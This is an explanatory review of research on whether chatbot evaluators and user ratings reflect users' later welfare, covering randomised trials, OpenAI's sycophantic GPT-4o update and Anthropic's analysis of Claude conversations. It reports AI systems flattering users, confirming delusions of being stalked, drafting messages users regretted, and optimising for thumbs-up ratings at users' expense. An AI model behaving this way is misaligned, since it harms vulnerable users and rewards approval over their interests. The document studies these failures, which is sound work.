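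After four weeks, the friendlier versions had made no detectable difference to emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social contact), but they had made people more attached. Participants with a friendlier version were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points more eager to seek an AI companion in future. Attachment was strongest with moderately friendly versions, and the most effusive ones put some people off.

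The topic of conversation had an effect that few rubrics would predict. The trial randomly assigned some participants to talk about their feelings and others to talk about British policy debates. After a month, the first group's emotional health was slightly worse, by 0.06 standard deviations. In a second trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation. Compared with them, the people who had discussed their feelings for a month were no worse off, while those who had discussed policy were a little better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that discussing feelings was more a missed opportunity than a direct harm, although people weren't randomly assigned between the two trials.

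Ratings can drift upwards too. In September 2026, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Tailored to you*, a five-day trial of personalised chatbots. The 992 participants spent 15 to 20 minutes a day talking to one of three chatbots about their relationships. One kept no information between sessions, one received summaries of earlier conversations, and one had a profile based on a long questionnaire.

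Participants rated the chatbot as more useful and more competent with each session, and felt closer to it. The increases were similar in all three groups. Usefulness ratings rose by about 0.14 points per session, even though one of the chatbots kept no memory of earlier days. A company whose ratings rose over a week might credit its personalisation when users were mostly getting used to the product.

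Personalisation had mixed effects. After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than the group without personalisation, perhaps because personalisation seemed presumptuous so early on, but the gap then narrowed. By the end, people whose chatbot had no personalisation or used conversation summaries felt less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice than they had before the study. People whose chatbot used the questionnaire showed no such drop. All three groups used AI, so the trial can't show how much of the drop AI caused.

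Akbulut and colleagues measured attitudes rather than well-being, and the trials that measured well-being disagree slightly. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, giving the chatbot personal details raised advice-following from 73.6% to 77.7% and later well-being by 0.05, but not above the hobby group's level. In the four-week British trial, a memory of past conversations made no difference to emotional or social health. These results give little reason for a rubric to add or subtract points just because an answer uses what the chatbot knows about someone.

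### Supportive messages and loneliness

The trial that comes closest to comparing an evaluator's ranking with an outcome is a four-week study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive, engaging one, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they liked.

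LLM judges then checked the chatbot's messages for particular behaviours. The table shows some of their results alongside how people were doing at the end of the trial. The last two rows compare people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time each day.

| | Text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages classed as empathetic | 47.4% | 28.5% | 42.7% |
| Messages classed as validating feelings | 15.5% | 8.7% | 10.7% |
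| Average use per day | 4.4 minutes | 5.6 minutes | 6.2 minutes |
| Loneliness compared with text (scale of 1 to 4) | – | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence compared with text (scale of 1 to 5) | – | −0.07 | −0.11 |

The text version also did the most to remind users of the value of human company and suggest social activities. An evaluator that rewarded supportive messages would have rated it highest. Yet for the same amount of use, people who typed ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot than either group that spoke.

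This doesn't prove that supportive messages make people lonely. The differences are tiny, and text differs from speech in many other ways. People who typed also revealed more about themselves, which may have strengthened their attachment. Comparing people "at equal use" is a further problem because people talked for longer with the voices. Matching on time therefore compares typical text users with voice users who talked less than usual for their group, and random assignment no longer ensures that the two are alike. The voices' advantage also faded among heavy users.

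On average, participants became very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the holiday season, caused these changes. Heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and dependent they were at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so something else in their lives may explain both their heavier use and their worse outcomes.

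The outcomes sometimes conflicted. With the same amount of use, people who discussed personal subjects were 0.03 points lonelier than people who chose their own subjects, but 0.06 points less dependent. Combining these outcomes into a single measure of welfare requires deciding how much weight to give each, and no trial can settle that.

### Comparing scores with outcomes case by case

All these trials compare groups. A more direct test would score each conversation, follow up with each person, and check whether people whose conversations scored higher were better off later. No published study seems to have done this with an evaluator of AI advice and a later measure of welfare, although several come close.

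In the British advice trial, Luettgau and colleagues had GPT-4o score each conversation for sycophancy and compared the scores with whether people later followed the advice. The overall score was unrelated to whether they did. But when the researchers looked at its five parts separately, people whose chatbot had flattered them more or sought more validation were more likely to have followed its advice. With five parts tested, one or two links could easily appear by chance. People also don't necessarily benefit from advice they follow, and the researchers didn't report a comparison between the harm scores and well-being.

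*Adapting from Downturns* (2026) studied text-based crisis counselling given by human volunteers and staff, not AI. An LLM judge read the last six turns of each conversation and rated from 1 to 5 how well it had ended. The ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with a separate, rule-based measure of whether the person seeking help had disengaged. Of the conversations that ended in disengagement, 94% got a rating of 3 or less. This is evidence that the ratings reflected something about the person's reaction. But disengagement was measured within the same conversation, so it doesn't show how the person was the next day.

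Medical chatbots would suit such a test because a patient's later diagnosis can show whether the advice was right. Developers often begin with simulated patients. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes this approach in Kenya, South Africa and India for triage chatbots, which decide how urgently someone needs care. An evaluator compared each chatbot's decision with the correct level of urgency, which in Kenya and South Africa came from a single clinician. The researchers based the simulated patients on real conversations but still consider monitoring after launch necessary, because real users vary more in language and literacy.

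The number of people needed for a case-by-case test depends on how strong the link is. For the usual standard, an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of *r* at the 5% significance level, it is roughly

people needed = (2.8/r)²

Detecting a correlation of 0.1 would require about 780 people, and detecting one of 0.05 would require about 3,100. Luettgau and colleagues had transcripts and follow-up answers from roughly 1,900 advised participants, enough to detect a correlation of about 0.065. The data for a first test therefore probably already exist, at least for a score that varies more than the harm score.

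Even a clear correlation between scores and later welfare would be hard to interpret, because users also shape the conversation. Someone with a small problem and a supportive family may describe it calmly, get a tidy answer that scores well, and be fine a month later whatever the chatbot said, while someone in serious trouble may have a messier conversation and a worse month. The score would then predict welfare even if the advice had no effect on it.

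Randomising the answers would solve this. The chatbot could write two answers to each question, the evaluator could score both, and the user could see one chosen at random. If users who got the higher-scoring answers were better off later, the evaluator would have picked out something that helps. Researchers would need about 3,100 people in total to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, and about 12,500 to detect a difference of 0.05. That is a lot for a university but not for a company with millions of users. However, researchers could only include answers they considered acceptable, so the experiment would not test the evaluator on the dangerous answers that matter most.

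## Evidence from AI systems in public use

Records of public chatbot use include dangerous answers that people received, some of which no researcher would be allowed to give in a trial. They also cover people with real problems who chose to talk to the chatbot without being paid. But there is rarely a comparison group to show how these people would have fared without the chatbot.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

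On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of its GPT-4o model, then began withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version was too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

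OpenAI's automated tests of the new version generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users while the rest keep the old one, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they meant its tone and style and didn't mention sycophancy. The release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while. OpenAI had to choose between the good test results and a few testers' impressions, and it released the update.

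By Sunday 27 April, early usage and user feedback had made the problem obvious. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. In its first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The A/B test was a weak safeguard because OpenAI scores these tests partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to score well on them. The expert testers noticed something because they judged the model by a different standard.

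Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as reasons to block a release, even if A/B tests look good. It planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to release some updates to volunteers first. In October 2025 it added tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard safety testing.

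The case shows that users' approval can favour a model that is worse by its developer's own standard, even when experienced people are checking. It doesn't show how often this happens, because companies rarely publish accounts of updates that went well, and a milder shift towards flattery might never have attracted attention. OpenAI also changed several things at once and published no results with each change removed in turn, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

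No one measured whether users were worse off during those few days. The main reason to think some were is that, in randomised experiments, flattery made people less willing to repair a quarrel. Approval was still of some use as a signal, since feedback from the wider public helped expose the fault that the small early test had missed.

### Engagement on social media

Social media companies have relied on a similar proxy for much longer. Their ranking systems predict which posts a user will click, like, share or reply to, and show those first. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the resulting feeds with what users said they wanted. In early 2023 they collected the posts Twitter's algorithm put at the top of people's feeds and the posts the same people would have seen in a chronological feed,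 then asked the users about both.

The algorithm showed people more angry posts and more posts hostile to their political opponents. People said these posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm picked. Across all topics, however, they slightly preferred its choices. The overall average therefore hid a difference: engagement was a tolerable proxy for people's preferences on most posts but a bad one on political posts.

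Unlike the GPT-4o case, this study had each person rate posts from both feeds. It measured their opinions of the posts, though, not how their lives went. Ranking posts by what people said they wanted reduced the anger, but it also risked showing people less from the other political side.

### Evaluators that read real conversations

Companies can also run automated evaluators on ordinary conversations, which avoids the question of whether simulated users behave like real ones. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from about a week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could lead users to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement, or let the AI make decisions that depend on their personal values.

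A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" for each kind of risk. It also summarized the patterns it found, so the researchers didn't have to read anyone's private messages.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe distortion of a user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In some of these, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence services were stalking them. At the same rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 cases of severe belief distortion daily. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

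These figures describe what could happen, but some users later reported what they had done. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and many regretted it immediately. A recurring complaint was "it wasn't me". Signs that a user had acted against their own values in this way appeared in 0.018% of conversations. The true rate is probably higher, since many people who regret a message won't return to tell the chatbot.

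Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This fits what happened with GPT-4o, at another company and over a much longer period.

The ratings were different when a conversation showed that the harm had already happened. They were well below average when users had acted against their own values, probably because many of these users expressed regret, but above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they still believed it. Asking people for ratings later, as Anderson and colleagues propose, may therefore detect bad decisions better than false beliefs.

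The comparison is between different conversations, not between two answers to the same person, so people who want agreement may both draw more of it out of a chatbot and press thumbs-up more readily. A separate experiment gave a milder result. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts, chosen because they tempt a model to take over the user's judgement. Picking the answers that scored highest with one of Anthropic's reward models neither raised nor lowered by much the share that took over the user's judgement.

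Among the conversations that users rated, risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. That rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or the kind of person who rates conversations may have changed. Sharma and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations because they had no comparison group that kept using the old models.

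### Counting rare events

Evaluators that work well on a balanced set of test cases can fail badly when they search for something rare. Suppose one user in 1,000 is in crisis, and a detector flags every one of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it flags all 100 people in crisis and 999 others, or about ten false alarms for each true case. Someone who treated every flag as correct would conclude that 1.1% of users were in crisis, when the true figure is 0.1%.

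A company can try to subtract the false alarms, much as Jain and colleagues corrected for judges that approve too often, but it has to know the false alarm rate very precisely. If the real rate is 1%, an estimate of 0.9% gives a corrected share of 0.2%, twice the true share, and an estimate of 1.1% gives a corrected share of zero.

Estimates like those in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) have this difficulty. OpenAI estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people.

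OpenAI's detectors must be far more precise than the one in the example, or they would have flagged many more people. If 0.07% is simply the share of users they flagged, then for at least half of those flags to be correct, the detectors can wrongly flag no more than about one user in 2,900. The post doesn't state the detectors' error rates, so readers can't check this. It does say that the estimates may change materially and that OpenAI accepts some false alarms to avoid missing too many real cases.

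Missed cases are harder to count than false alarms. Staff can read a sample of flagged conversations and see how many are mistakes. But in the example above, if a detector caught only half of the people in crisis, staff would have to check about 2,000 unflagged users, on average, to find each person it missed.

How much the false alarms matter depends on what happens after a flag. Ten false alarms for every true case may be acceptable if the system only shows a helpline number, but not if the company calls the police.

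Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their evaluator's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because an evaluator that called every conversation "mild" would meet it in all but the severe cases. The 0.076% rate comes to about 1,140 conversations in their main sample, and a false alarm rate of only 0.05% would account for 750 of them. The screening step also missed about a tenth of the conversations with a moderate or severe rating on any measure, so there are errors in both directions.

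The researchers themselves found one kind of false alarm. They asked the evaluator to find users who treated Claude as an authority over them, sometimes calling it "Master", but the second-largest group it returned was users who wanted Claude to call *them* "Master". The researchers say their method gives a broad picture, not precise rates.

OpenAI also used automated graders to check whether an update to GPT-5 had improved its replies. The table shows how much less often the new version gave replies that fell short of OpenAI's guidelines. The figures in the first column are calculated from OpenAI's published test scores.

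| Subject | Automated test, compared with earlier GPT-5 | Real traffic, compared with earlier GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | about 80% | 42% |

The automated tests show the largest fall for two of the three subjects, perhaps partly because of how OpenAI chose the cases. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the new tests for emotional reliance and mental health used cases that existing models weren't yet handling well. The older model was therefore bound to score badly on them. The clinicians' figures have a different baseline, so they aren't directly comparable with the others, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. All nine figures show improvement, so the replies probably did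 get better by OpenAI's standard, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. None of the figures measure whether the people in crisis were better off.

### Apps and developer access

Researchers usually test a chatbot through a programming interface that sends messages straight to the model. Most people use an app or website, which can add its own instructions, filters and memory. A benchmark may therefore measure a version of the chatbot that few people use.

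Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, compared how GPT-4o and GPT-5 behaved through developer access and on ChatGPT's own website. They used 14 opening messages about conspiracies, delusions and pseudoscience, and had a language model play the user for 20 turns. Each model went through all 14 conversations once by each route, and research assistants pasted the messages into the website by hand. Two research assistants graded each reply for flattery, reinforcing delusions, suggesting outside help and five other behaviours.

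GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through developer access as on the website, and it suggested outside help about 40 times less often. With GPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5. These figures imply that the ratio was roughly six or more through developer access, so a benchmark run that way, as is usual, would have exaggerated the improvement. This gives some reason to think that Transluce's results for GPT-4o, which came from developer access, overstate how often the app reinforced people's delusions.

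Fourteen conversations per setting is a small sample, and the two graders' scores for individual behaviours had a correlation of only 0.41. Something besides the way people reach the model may also have changed. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same developer version two months apart, its behaviour reversed completely. A company can alter a model without renaming it, so an evaluator's score may be out of date within months.

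Transluce obtained special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to study how the apps differ from developer access for more recent models. The apps showed banners that point to sources of help, but otherwise weren't generally safer. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which covered different models and behaviours and also found no consistent advantage for the website.

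Axios' *Study* (2026) reports Transluce's finding that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same response. For example, a model may urge a user to seek support and still help with practical preparations for death. An evaluator that only checked whether the reply referred the user to help would pass it.

### People who use AI companions

On Character.AI, people talk to invented characters that can act as friends, mentors or romantic partners. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adult users about their life satisfaction, mood, loneliness and social support, and 237 of them also donated their chats. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026.

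People who used the chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being overall. But those who used them mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users, by 0.48 on a standardised scale (95% interval 0.25 to 0.70). The gap was wider among people who used the chatbots intensively or confided in them a lot. A company that treated heavy use as a sign of benefit could therefore be wrong about people who use chatbots mainly for companionship.

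These findings are correlational. People with fewer close relationships with friends and relatives were more likely to use the chatbots mainly for companionship, and they also tended to have lower well-being. Loneliness may have led them to use the chatbots, rather than the chatbots making them lonely. Stanford University (2026) writes that confiding in chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse", but a single survey cannot establish that causal claim.

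It was also unclear who counted as a companion user. Only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main purpose, but a language model classified 51% as companion users based on how they described their relationship with the chatbot. Among those who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that an automated method classed as companionship. Some of these conversations were probably role-play that users saw as entertainment.

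The randomised trials of friendly chatbots lasted about a month, which may be too short for any effect on friendships to appear. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. After adjusting for how people were doing at the start and how much they used chatbots later, the researchers found no direct link between initial use and well-being a year on. But people who used chatbots heavily at the start tended to continue, and continued heavy use was associated with slightly lower well-being. Heavy users also spent less time with others in person, and adjusting for this removed most of the association.

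The links from early use through later use to well-being were tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 on a standardised scale. The second survey measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later well-being at the same time, so the order of events is unknown. Someone who became depressed during the year might have stopped seeing friends and turned to a chatbot as a result. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants didn't complete the second survey, and they may have fared better or worse than those who did.
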